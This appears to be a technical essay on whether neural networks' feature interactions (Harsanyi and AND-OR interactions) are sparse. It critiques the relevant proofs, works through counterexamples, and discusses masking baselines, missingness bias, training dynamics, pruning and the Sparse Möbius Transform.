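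Comparing the count with the bound is a weak test of the theory. By the definition of $\eta^{(k)}$, the bound equals the total strength of the interactions divided by the threshold. Such a bound holds for any list of numbers. If strengths add up to 10, no more than 200 of them can be 0.05 or larger. When the bound is calculated from the measured totals and cancellation ratios, the count falls below it even for a network that violates all three assumptions. The comparison shows that the bound is about four to seven times the real count, but not whether the assumptions cause the sparsity.

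The order limit also had almost no effect in this comparison, because Ren and colleagues set $M = 9$ with ten features, which excludes only the interaction among all ten.

### A function that satisfies the assumptions without being sparse

The three assumptions don't guarantee sparsity when $M$ is this close to $n$. For example, a function of ten features could have an output that depends only on how many are kept and is 0 when all are masked.

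| Features kept | Output | Interaction value of each set of this size | Number of sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 45 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 120 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 210 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 252 |
| 6 | 2.1 | −6.9 | 210 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 10.15 | 120 |
| 8 | 2.3 | −12.7 | 45 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

The output never falls as features are added. The output per kept feature never rises, so the third assumption holds with $p = 1$, well within the measured range. No interaction has an order above 9. Interactions of the same order don't cancel, because they all have the same value. Yet all 1,022 sets of one to nine features have interactions more than 5% as strong as the strongest one.

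This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $\delta$ can be large. The paper's upper bound on $\delta$ contains a factor $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a weighted sum of the leading coefficients of the different orders. The proof shows that $\lambda$ isn't zero, but $\lambda$ can be very close to zero when the totals of different orders cancel. Here the totals alternate in sign and reach −1,449 at order 6, but add up to only 2.5. $\delta$ is then about 2.2, so $n^{p+\delta}$ is about 1,450 instead of 10.

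A small $M$ rules out this kind of function, but then most of the sparsity comes from the order limit itself. Suppose there are 100 features, no interaction above order 2, and $p = 1.5$. The order limit alone cuts the number of candidate interactions from about $10^{30}$ to 5,051. The other two assumptions keep the sum of all pairwise interactions between −50 and about +99 times the average effect of a single feature. If the pairs all have the same sign, at most about 1,970 of the 4,950 can exceed 5% of that average effect. If the cancellation ratio is below about 0.4, the argument excludes no pairs.

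The case for this theorem therefore depends heavily on evidence that high-order interactions are weak. Ren and colleagues plot interaction strength by order for the same three language models and find values close to zero at high orders. But those values come from an AND-OR fit that can also adjust the outputs, and as calculated earlier, small adjustments can remove very large high-order interactions.

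### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues no longer assume a limit on the order or a polynomial limit on how fast the output falls. They keep the requirement that the average output rises with the number of features kept, and add a smoothness criterion. Let $\bar v^{(k)}$ be the average output with $k$ features kept, scaled so that the output is 0 for the fully masked input and less than 1 for the complete one. Then

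$$\left|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}\right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. In other words, the average gain from one more feature can't change abruptly. The function in the table, which alternates between jumps and pauses, would need a $C$ of about 4.

OR interactions make the average outputs easier to describe. As more features are kept, the contribution of pairwise ANDs to the average output grows slowly at first and then faster, while that of pairwise ORs grows quickly at first and then more slowly. A mixture of a few such curves with modest totals can produce a gently curved rise.

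For a given sequence of averages, Zhang and colleagues compute the smallest sum of absolute totals that reproduces every average to within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$M = \min \sum_{k=0}^{n} \left( |A^{(k)}_{\text{and}}| + |A^{(k)}_{\text{or}}| \right).$$

Here $M$ no longer stands for the highest order. The cancellation ratio now covers all orders at once:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_k \left(|A^{(k)}_{\text{and}}| + |A^{(k)}_{\text{or}}|\right)}{\sum_S \left(|I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|\right)}.$$

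If the numerator equals $M$, the total strength of all interactions is $M/\eta$. The interactions stronger than $\epsilon$ each use up more than $\epsilon$ of this total, so their number can't exceed

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

To find typical values of $M$, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 artificial sequences of averages that met the two criteria for each choice of $n$, $C$ and $\epsilon$. The 95th percentile of $M$ was at most 7.8 for some numbers of features and at most 108.5 for others. In real networks, $\eta$ averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. The experiments set $\epsilon$ to 2% of the average output gap, or 0.02 on the scaled output.

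Even the smaller value of $M$ gives a loose limit for ten features, which have 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions.

| Cancellation ratio | $U$ with $M = 7.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$ | Share of the 2,048 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.376, average for language models | 1,037 | 51% |
| 0.247, average for image classifiers | 1,579 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 3,900 | 190% |

At the average ratios, the limit is below the number of candidates but far above the measured averages of 10 to 79 significant interactions. Below a ratio of about 0.19, the limit exceeds the number of candidates and so rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues report that $\eta$ exceeds 0.1 for 96.6% of language-model inputs and 86.9% of image inputs, so for about 13% of images the limit can be 3,900 or more.

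These figures may be too pessimistic for many inputs. The value 7.8 is the highest over the settings of $C$ and $\epsilon$, so the percentile at $\epsilon = 0.02$ could be lower. If the averages rise in a straight line, $M$ is only about 1, and $U$ is about 133 for language models and 202 for image classifiers. Computing $M$ from each network's own averages could settle this, and requires only a small optimisation over $n + 1$ numbers.

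The limit should become more useful as $n$ grows, if $\eta$ doesn't shrink. With $M = 108.5$, $U$ is about 14,400 or 22,000, depending on the type of network. That is still many interactions, but it would be about 1% of the 2.1 million candidates for 20 features.

$M$ is the smallest sum of totals consistent with the averages, but the fitted interactions that researchers extract can have larger totals. In that case, the true limit is larger than $M/(\eta\epsilon)$.

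### The role of cancellation

Average outputs don't limit interactions that cancel out others of the same order. If a function of ten features satisfies both criteria, we can add 3 to the Harsanyi interactions of half of the 252 sets of five features and subtract 3 from those of the other half without changing the total for order 5. Every average therefore stays the same, and so does $M$. Only the cancellation ratio changes, yet the function can gain about 250 significant interactions.

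Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured this ratio and did not derive it. I think this is the biggest weakness of both proofs, because a high ratio may be a result of sparsity. If $N$ interactions of the same order have equal strength and random signs, their ratio is typically about $0.8/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.05 for all 252 sets of five features out of ten, and 0.002 for the 184,756 sets of ten features out of 20. If only five interactions are non-zero, the ratio is about 0.36. A network with few strong interactions will therefore tend to have a high ratio, so observing one doesn't explain why the interactions are few. A full explanation would have to derive the ratio from something else, such as a reason for interactions of the same order to share a sign.

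The theorems also cover only part of the sparsity thesis, because they limit how many interactions exceed the threshold but not the combined effect of those below it. The accuracy of short surrogates is therefore still an experimental finding. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), a later paper from the same research programme, states that a small number of interactions has been proved to be able to explain a network's inference on an input, but the proof depends on several conditions, one of which is close to the conclusion itself.

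### Training and architecture

Changes in a network's interactions during training give some independent support for the idea that high-order interactions are a form of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-16 from scratch for 256 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its interactions on 200 images during training. At first, the medium- and high-order interactions weakened while the low-order ones grew. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was at orders 1 and 2. Once the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order interactions grew again.

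The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it can't be the only reason high-order interactions are weak. The result also implies that a heavily overfitted network should fit the theory less well than one whose training stopped early.

Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task and not the architecture. Research on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, suggests that architecture contributes too. The relevant property is sensitivity, which measures how much the output changes when a single input feature changes. It has an exact connection to Fourier coefficients. Write $T \oplus i$ for the set $T$ with feature $i$ switched from kept to masked or the reverse. Switching feature $i$ flips the sign of exactly those parities that contain it, so the output changes by twice the sum of their terms. Squaring, averaging over masked inputs and adding over all features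 gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_T\big[(v(T) - v(T \oplus i))^2\big] = \sum_{S} |S|\, F(S)^2.$$

The right-hand side counts each squared coefficient once for every feature in its set. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives an average order, weighted by each set's share of that variance. If that average is 2, sets of ten or more features can account for at most 20% of the variance. A function with low sensitivity is therefore close to a low-degree function.

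Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, and that trained ones learn such functions first. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this theoretically in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points in weight space, which makes them hard to reach and maintain during training.

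This is a better-supported reason to expect low-order interactions than an argument about what good classifiers ought to do. But low degree doesn't imply sparsity, because a function of 100 features could include interactions among all 161,700 triples and still have low sensitivity. The theory also applies more directly to changes to real tokens than to replacing words with a baseline embedding.

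A more general claim is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions of any kind. *Why AI works* argues that deep layered machines tend to produce the simplest program that generates the required output. Even if that is right, a short program can have many interactions. For example, parity takes one line of code, but all of its Harsanyi interactions are non-zero.

Decision trees make the link between simplicity and sparsity more precise. A tree of depth $d$ checks whether each of at most $d$ features is masked before it gives an output, so each leaf expands into at most $2^d$ ANDs or $2^d$ parities. With at most $2^d$ leaves, the tree has at most $4^d$ non-zero interactions, all of order at most $d$. For depth 3, that is at most 64, however many features the model has. A sum of 100 such trees has at most 6,400.

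*ProxySPEX* fits sums of trees to the outputs of language models on masked inputs. If a modest number of shallow trees predicts those outputs well, the model is close to a function with few interactions, in both the AND basis and the Fourier basis. The trees predict the output for each masked input, unlike the averages in the two proofs, so cancellation isn't a problem. But a good fit doesn't explain why a language model should resemble a sum of shallow trees.

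### Sparse effects in the world

A network may have few significant interactions because the relationship it learned has few. Statisticians who design experiments have long relied on effect sparsity, the principle that only a few of many possible effects matter. The textbook chapter *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* presents this principle as a guide for finding interactions in designed experiments and extends it to predictive models.

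Some systematic evidence supports the principle. In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to quantify effect sparsity and other regularities among single-factor effects and interactions. These experiments have much the same design as masking. However, engineers choose factors they already expect to matter, and a handful of machine settings is very different from the words in a paragraph.

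Proteins are a harder test, because researchers can measure thousands of variants with mutations at several positions. The counterpart of an interaction value is epistasis, the difference between the combined effect of mutations and the sum of their separate effects. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* fits models with terms for single positions, pairs and triples to a collection of these data sets. It then ranks the terms by how much variance they explain and adds them one at a time until the model predicts protein function with an R-squared of 0.9 on held-out data.

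Between 6 and 44 terms were enough, out of as many as 160,000. The only exception was the protein GB1, whose mutated positions researchers had chosen because they were rich in interactions. This suggests that the choice of features can affect sparsity in the world as well as in networks.

The number of terms needed also rises slowly with the number of possible variants. Extrapolating this trend, the paper predicts that a protein with 100 variable positions and two options at each would need about 10,000 of the $10^{30}$ possible terms. That is a tiny fraction, but still far too many terms for a person to read. The paper considered only terms up to order 3, and an R-squared of 0.9 is a lower standard than the 0.997 reported for the AND-OR surrogates.

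Sparsity in the world would also help explain why learning works. A function with $10^{30}$ independent interactions can't be learned from any realistic amount of data. Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022), in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, study how the sparsity of a protein's fitness function affects how much data is needed to learn it. By the same logic, the tasks that networks learn from limited data probably have a fairly simple structure, so measurements on successful networks may overstate how common sparsity is among all possible tasks.

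The protein research also shows that sparsity depends on the scale of the output. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, use models in which a sparse hidden function passes through an increasing function, and experiments measure only the result. This second step can turn a sparse function into a dense one. Suppose each of ten features adds 1 to a hidden score, with no interactions, and the measured output is 2 to the power of that score. The output doubles with every feature kept, and all 1,023 Harsanyi interactions of non-empty sets equal 1. Taking the logarithm removes every interaction above order 1. A network that has learned such a relationship perfectly could look sparse or dense depending on whether we study its log odds or its probabilities.

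A network also does not automatically inherit the sparsity of what it is trained on. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* presents a method that pushes a network towards a sparse Fourier spectrum while it learns a protein's function from few examples. The method would be of little use if ordinary training always found the sparse solution.

For language and images, interaction values also depend on the network's behaviour on inputs that don't occur in the world, such as a film review in which half the words have been replaced by a baseline embedding. Unlike a real review, such an input has no right output. Some networks, such as BERT, were trained to fill in masked words. A network without such training could follow a sparse rule on every real review and still respond irregularly to masked ones.

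## When are interactions not sparse?

Ren and colleagues describe five situations in which a network's Harsanyi interactions may not be sparse. Each breaks at least one assumption of their proof: that no interaction exceeds a certain order, that the average output rises as more features are kept, or that this average doesn't fall too fast as features are masked.

| Situation | Assumption that fails | What can restore sparsity |
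| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise in the output | order limit | removing the noise, if it is small |
| Output that flips with each extra feature kept | rising averages | Fourier coefficients |
| OR of many features | order limit | an OR interaction |
| Periodic function | order limit, rising averages | usually neither basis |
| Task that needs every input, such as parity | rising averages, and possibly the limit on the fall | Fourier coefficients, for parity |

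### Functions that break the assumptions

Noise makes interactions dense because computing them by inclusion-exclusion amplifies it. Averaging repeated runs reduces random noise, but a deterministic network's irregularities are the same in every run, so a cleaning step that removes them also removes part of the function the network computes.

The second case is an output that depends only on how many features are kept. In Ren and colleagues' example, the output is +1 when that number is odd and −1 when it is even. This is a parity function, so all its Harsanyi interactions are non-zero, but only one of its Fourier coefficients is.

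A function that depends only on how many features are kept can still have sparse interactions. If the output is $g(k)$ when $k$ features are kept, every set of $k$ features has the same interaction value, the $k$-th finite difference of $g$ at zero. For $g(k) = k^2$, that is 1 for each single feature, 2 for each pair and 0 for every larger set. Interactions become dense when $g$ is far from a low-degree polynomial, even if $g$ always increases with $k$. The function tabulated in the previous section depends only on the count and satisfies all three assumptions, but it has 1,022 significant interactions. A list of $n + 1$ outputs completely describes any function that depends only on the count.

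A network computes a wide OR if, for example, it recognises the sky when at least one of many patches is blue. Ren and colleagues suggest treating the whole OR as one concept and removing it, after which the rest of the output is likely to be sparse. This works less well if the network needs several blue patches. "At least two of ten" has 1,013 Harsanyi (AND) interactions but only 11 OR interactions, with a value of 1 for each set of nine patches and −9 for all ten. "At least five of ten" has 638 Harsanyi interactions and 386 OR interactions. Neither ANDs nor ORs suit a threshold in the middle, though a mixture of the two might need fewer interactions.

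The periodic example is $v(S) = \sin\left(\sum_{i \in S} x_i\right)$, where masked features add nothing to the sum. Writing the sine as the imaginary part of a complex exponential turns inclusion and exclusion into a product of factors $e^{ix_j} - 1$, so

$$|I(S)| \le \prod_{j \in S} 2\left|\sin(x_j/2)\right|.$$

If every $x_j$ is 0.2, each extra feature multiplies this limit by about 0.2, and high-order interactions are tiny. If every $x_j$ is 2, the factor is 1.68, and the interaction among ten features has a strength of about 99 although the output never exceeds 1. A periodic function is therefore a problem for sparsity mainly when single features move the sum through a large part of a cycle. In that case, the Fourier coefficients are usually spread over many sets too. The sum inside the sine has no interactions, but we can't recover it from the output because many sums have the same sine.

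Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ANDs and ORs are not the only possible representation and that networks may encode other types of pattern.

### Counting ones in a binary sequence

To test the fifth case, Ren and colleagues trained a small network to classify sequences of ten binary digits by whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The network had three layers of 100 neurons each. After 50,000 training iterations on 1,000 random sequences, it classified all of them correctly.

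This network's exponent $p$ was about 9.9 to 19.7. With $p = 9.9$, the third assumption requires an input with half its features masked to keep only about 0.1% of the average output, so the assumption excludes almost nothing. For the language models, whose $p$ was at most about 1.5, it requires at least 35%.

The experiment is weaker evidence than a count of interactions would have been, because it shows only that one condition for the proof is nearly empty on this task. The network's perfect accuracy was on its training sequences. Only 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits exist, and 1,000 draws with repetition would cover about 640 of them, so the network could have memorised those without learning parity.

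Even a network that computes parity perfectly can have sparse interactions on some inputs. If the baseline value is 0, masking a digit that is already 0 does not change the input, so a sequence with three ones has only seven non-zero interactions, while a sequence of ten ones has 1,023.

Ordinary tasks contain small parities, although Ren and colleagues regard parity as untypical of classification. For example, each "not" in a sentence can reverse its meaning, so the sentiment may depend on whether the number of negations is odd or even. With two or three negations, such a parity adds only a few interactions.

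### How the baseline value changes the count

The choice of baseline value can also make interactions sparse or dense. Consider the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with the same baseline value $b$ for each feature. When the features in $S$ are kept, the output is $b^{3-|S|}$, and the interaction value is

$$I(S) = (1-b)^{|S|}\, b^{3-|S|}.$$

| Baseline value | Fully masked output | Each single feature | Each pair | All three | Non-zero interactions | Non-zero Fourier coefficients, with the constant |
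| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 7 | 8 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of interactions can depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a masked feature. With a baseline of 0, the product of three features that each equal 1 has a single interaction, because masking any feature sets the product to zero and the function is an AND of all three. With a baseline of 2, masking a feature doubles the output, and the same product at the same input has seven interactions: −4 for each feature, +2 for each pair and −1 for the triple. They sum to −7, the difference between the real output of 1 and the fully masked output of 8.

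Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. A product of terms $x_j - \delta_j$ is a single interaction if each baseline value equals $\delta_j$, the value at which the product vanishes. If $m$ baseline values are wrong, the product can become up to $2^m$ interactions, counting the empty set. The extra interactions all have a lower order than the original, so a wrong baseline can make a high-order effect look like a collection of simple ones.

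The choice of baseline can also change a feature's apparent importance. The paper's example is $(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$, where the output is 1. With baselines of 2 for $x_p$ and 3 for $x_q$, both Shapley values are 0.5. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the interaction values are −4 for $p$, −3 for $q$ and 6 for the pair. The Shapley values are then −1 for $p$ and 0 for $q$.

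In images, a poor baseline can leave information behind or add new information. For example, if the forehead in a picture of a bird is masked by blurring, it may still partly resemble a forehead. Masking it then doesn't remove the whole joint effect of the forehead, eyes and beak, and the remainder appears as an interaction between the eyes and beak. If black regions replace all three parts, they may form a line that the network responds to as a new pattern.

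### Choosing the baseline for sparsity

Ren, Zhou and colleagues propose learning the baseline values that give the simplest explanation, meaning those that remove the most existing interactions without introducing new ones. They compare masking methods by the ratio of interaction effects that remain or newly appear in the masked inputs, where lower is better.

| Baseline | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
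| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Average given the visible features | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean baseline is the best of the four standard methods for digits and the worst for photographs, so a default that suits one network can be poor for another. The learned baseline has the lowest ratio on both datasets, as expected, because the method searches for baselines with a low ratio.

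If researchers choose baselines because they make interactions sparse, the resulting sparsity is not independent evidence that networks are sparse. Ren and colleagues describe the learned baselines as an application of sparsity, so the argument can easily become circular, with sparsity used to justify a baseline that helps produce it.

An unrestricted search for sparsity would end at the last row of the table for $x_1x_2x_3$, where the baseline equals the input. Masking then changes nothing, so every interaction is zero and the empty list reproduces all the outputs exactly. The search therefore needs a separate requirement that masking removes information. Ren, Zhou and colleagues found far fewer significant interactions for images of white noise than for normal images, which offers some support for using interactions to judge whether masking has removed information.

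The baseline that gives the sparsest interactions also depends on the index. For $x_1x_2x_3$, a baseline of 0 gives one nonzero Harsanyi interaction and eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, while a baseline of −1 gives seven and one.

Even with the index fixed, the sparsest baseline need not match the values at which the patterns in a formula vanish. For example, in $x_1x_2 + (x_1-2)(x_2-2)$, the first product vanishes at 0 and the second at 2. But the function equals $2(x_1-1)(x_2-1) + 2$, so a baseline of 1 gives a single interaction. Since both formulas describe the same function, we can't determine from its outputs which one contains the "true" patterns.

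A baseline can create only a limited amount of sparsity. If each of ten features is a single number, the baseline has only ten adjustable numbers, far fewer than the AND-OR fit. A fair test would fix the baselines before measuring sparsity, or run the same baseline search on the untrained network in the comparison suggested earlier. Reporting results for several ordinary baselines would also help.

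### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A network's response to a masked input may reflect the mask rather than the absence of the feature. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Its errors on masked scans consistently favoured "healthy".

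This is called missingness bias. The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs, $q_c$, with how often it does so on clean inputs, $p_c$:

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The bias is zero if the frequencies match. If a model predicts a tumour for 50% of the clean scans but 10% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. This measure can miss errors that cancel between classes, and it can include a justified change if masking hides real tumours.

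*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks misclassified images when any small part was masked. The networks seemed to rely on the shape of the mask. Explanations from LIME, a popular method that also removes parts of the image, became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

The effect of the bias on sparsity depends on its form. If each of ten patches lowers the output by 0.1 when it is black, only the single-feature values change. But if the output drops by 1 once more than half of the patches are black, the drop depends on whether at least five patches are visible, which is the "at least five of ten" rule again. A modest reaction to heavy masking can therefore add hundreds of strong interactions to a sparse function. Other biases could hide interactions, for example if the output hardly changes further once a few patches are black.

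To reduce this bias, researchers have tried filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the network on masked inputs, and altering its architecture so that it ignores masked regions. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the network unchanged and apply a linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that its predictions for masked inputs match those for the clean inputs as closely as possible. In tests on medical images, text and tables, the correction reduced the bias and often matched or beat methods that require more computation.

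They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked features. In a two-class model whose output is a single log-odds score, one correction for all masked inputs would multiply every interaction by the same factor and leave sparsity unchanged. Separate corrections add a term that depends on the number of features kept. This term could cancel a threshold effect like the one above, but it could also create interactions that the network didn't have.

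Another option is to train the model with random masks from the start. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that a stand-in value is ambiguous if it also occurs in real data. A 0, for example, could be a measurement or a missing value. A model that also receives the mask as an input during training can learn to average over the missing features given the visible ones. Its masked outputs then have a clear meaning, but as shown earlier, such averages can turn correlations in the data into interactions.

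Ren, Zhou and colleagues point out that inputs that look strange to people aren't necessarily a problem for a network, because different networks respond to different things. Finding out whether a particular mask distorts a network's output requires testing it on that network.

### Two phases of training

The distribution of interactions over orders changes as a network learns. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* tracks this in image classifiers, language models and a network for 3D point clouds, using datasets that range from handwritten digits and bird photographs to film reviews. The researchers selected ten random patches from each image, and counted an interaction as significant if its strength was at least 3% of the average output gap.

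Before training, most of a model's interaction strength is at medium orders. Strength would be distributed similarly across orders if the model's outputs had no pattern. In that case, the typical strength of a Harsanyi interaction grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each order. With ten features, there are more sets of five than of any other size, so the total strength peaks at order 6.

In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrink towards zero and low-order ones grow. In the second phase, the network gradually learns interactions of higher and higher order. This phase begins at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss starts to widen, the usual sign of overfitting.

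The paper's explanation treats training as a regression. The fully trained network's outputs $y(T)$ on the masked inputs are the target, and the interaction values $w_S$ are the weights to learn. Noise in the network's parameters makes each interaction's trigger unreliable, with a variance of $2^{|S|}\sigma^2$ that doubles with every order. Averaging over this noise gives the quantity to minimise:

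$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(y(T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T} w_S\Big)^2\Big] + \sigma^2 \sum_S 2^{|S|}\, w_S^2.$$

The second term penalises strong interactions, and high-order ones most. In a simplified case with only one interaction, of order $k$ and final value $w^*$, the solution is easy to work out. The interaction affects a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the masked inputs, so the best weight is

$$w = \frac{w^*}{1 + 4^k\sigma^2}.$$

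With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the network has learned 96% of a single-feature effect, 61% of a three-feature interaction and 9% of a five-feature interaction. With $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, it has learned 91% of the five-feature interaction. If noise declines during training, low-order interactions therefore appear before high-order ones. On this account, the first phase is the move from the random starting interactions to the solution for a large $\sigma^2$.

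The predicted distributions match the measured ones well, but this test is easier than it seems because the researchers take the final interactions from the trained network and choose the $\sigma^2$ that fits best at each stage. This leaves only the path to a known end point to be predicted. Much of the result also follows from the assumption that noise doubles with each order. That assumption is reasonable, since independent errors in the outputs have exactly this effect on Harsanyi interactions.

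The VGG-16 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, showed the same two phases. They used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, and measured interactions on one validation image per category.

Their comparison of networks trained on separate halves of the data suggests why the later interactions may be less useful. The two networks shared far more of the interaction strength at order 1 than at order 6. They also shared 42.7% of the strength for positive interactions but only 31.6% for negative ones. They still shared about a third of the strength at order 6, so high-order interactions aren't all noise.

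Neither study shows directly that networks become less sparse as they overfit. Both divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders, because outputs grow during training. The curves therefore show how strength is distributed across orders, not how many interactions are significant. A shift from pairs to sets of five allows more interactions to be significant, since ten features have 45 pairs and 252 sets of five, but a few strong interactions could produce the same shift.

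### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning a language model produces a similar sequence. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* follows Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as they learn from emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions. It sorts their interactions into those that fine-tuning removes, those it preserves and those it adds.

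Many high-order interactions disappear early in fine-tuning, and many new ones appear later. The positive and negative effects of the removed interactions nearly cancel, and almost none of them appear in a second language model. The preserved interactions are mostly low-order, and in most cases the second model shares more than half of their strength. The effects of the later additions also largely cancel, and the gap between training and test loss grows as they appear. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and that the useful stage is short.

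The study's way of sorting interactions probably exaggerates the turnover. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every measurement. One that drops just below the threshold once and then returns counts as newly emerged, even though the model had it from the start. Weak interactions near the threshold are most likely to be misclassified this way.

Pruning also removes high-order interactions first. Li and colleagues pruned well beyond the light stage described earlier (phase 1 in the table) and measured how much of the original interaction strength remained.

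| Stage of pruning | ResNet-56, parameters removed | VGG-19, parameters removed | Orders 1 to 3, strength preserved | Order 4 and above, strength preserved | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of phase 1 | 14.6% | 59.8% | about 82% | about 30% | about 92% |
| End of phase 2 | 39.7% | 77.4% | about 10% | about 1% | about 10% |
| End of phase 3 | 50.2% | 99.2% | about 10% | about 1% | about 10% |

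The images belong to ten categories, so an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. Accuracy and the low-order interactions both collapse in the second phase.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to all twelve of their networks by pruning one component at a time. When pruning did little harm, about 70% of the low-order interaction strength and 15% of the high-order strength remained. When it did serious harm, about 40% and 10% remained. The two cases therefore differed mainly in how much low-order strength was lost, while the loss of high-order strength was nearly the same.

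Both studies treat cancellation as a sign that the lost interactions were noise, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Every AND and OR interaction contributes to the output for the complete input, so if pruning leaves that output unchanged, the lost interactions must roughly cancel, unless new interactions or changes in the surviving ones make up the difference. The lost interactions could still have had large effects on masked inputs. To check this, researchers would have to compare the two networks' outputs on partly masked inputs as well as their accuracy on complete ones.

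## How can the significant interactions be found without testing every subset?

Measuring every interaction among $n$ features takes $2^n$ model calls, which in practice limits exhaustive tests to about 20 features. It takes less computation to list only the interactions up to some order $d$ and fit their values by regression, but with 100 features and $d = 5$, the list has about 79 million entries. In the *SPEX* experiments, fourth-order fits were feasible only for inputs with up to 15 features, third-order fits for up to 31 and second-order fits for up to 63.

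If only 100 of those 79 million interactions are significant, testing every one spends nearly all the computation on negligible interactions. Sparsity makes it possible to rule out many of them at once.

### Adding interactions together and taking them apart

If we vary only a few features and keep the rest unmasked, each value we measure is a sum of many interactions on the full input, by the earlier rule for interactions in context. Signal-processing engineers call this aliasing. It is a nuisance when researchers study ten words out of a long sentence, but a search algorithm can use it because, if most interactions are zero, many of these sums contain only one non-zero interaction.

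Take a model with four features and three non-zero Harsanyi interactions: 4 for {2, 4}, 5 for {1, 4} and −2 for {1, 3}. We don't know these values and can only run the model on masked inputs.

We first keep features 3 and 4 and mask features 1 and 2 in all four possible ways. The output is 0 with both masked, 3 with only feature 2 masked, 4 with only feature 1 masked, and 7 with neither masked. Inclusion-exclusion turns these outputs into sums over groups of interactions. The interactions that contain feature 2 but not feature 1 sum to 4, those that contain feature 1 but not feature 2 sum to 3, and those that contain both sum to 0.

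Repeating the procedure with one more feature masked throughout shows what is in a group. If the group contains a single interaction, that interaction disappears when it includes the masked feature and stays unchanged otherwise. Any other result means that the group contains several interactions. The table also shows a second round, which keeps features 1 and 2 and varies 3 and 4.

| Varied features | Group | Sum | Sums with one more feature masked | What the group holds |
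| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | contains 2, not 1 | 4 | 4 (mask 3), 0 (mask 4) | only {2, 4} |
| 1 and 2 | contains 1, not 2 | 3 | 5 (mask 3), −2 (mask 4) | several interactions |
| 3 and 4 | contains 3, not 4 | −2 | 0 (mask 1), −2 (mask 2) | only {1, 3} |
| 3 and 4 | contains 4, not 3 | 9 | 4 (mask 1), 5 (mask 2) | several interactions |

The first round isolates the interaction of {2, 4}. The second row is a collision, but the second round isolates one of its members, {1, 3}, with a value of −2. Subtracting that value wherever {1, 3} contributes changes the second row from 3, 5 and −2 to 5, 5 and 0. The remainder behaves like a single interaction that contains feature 4 but not feature 3, so it must be {1, 4}, with a value of 5. This step is called peeling because removing one interaction can reveal another.

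The example uses 15 of the 16 possible masked inputs, so it saves only one run. Kang and colleagues give a similar example with a six-word review, which needs 56 runs instead of 64. The savings are larger for longer inputs, because the number of runs no longer doubles with each added feature.

### The Sparse Möbius Transform

Kang and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform. If there are $K$ non-zero interactions, the algorithm uses a number of groups proportional to $K$, so that many groups contain just one interaction. It then repeats the measurements with each of the $n$ features masked in turn. This takes $O(Kn)$ model calls, or at most a constant times $Kn$. In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 non-zero interactions, the algorithm recovered the function perfectly from roughly 100,000 masked inputs.

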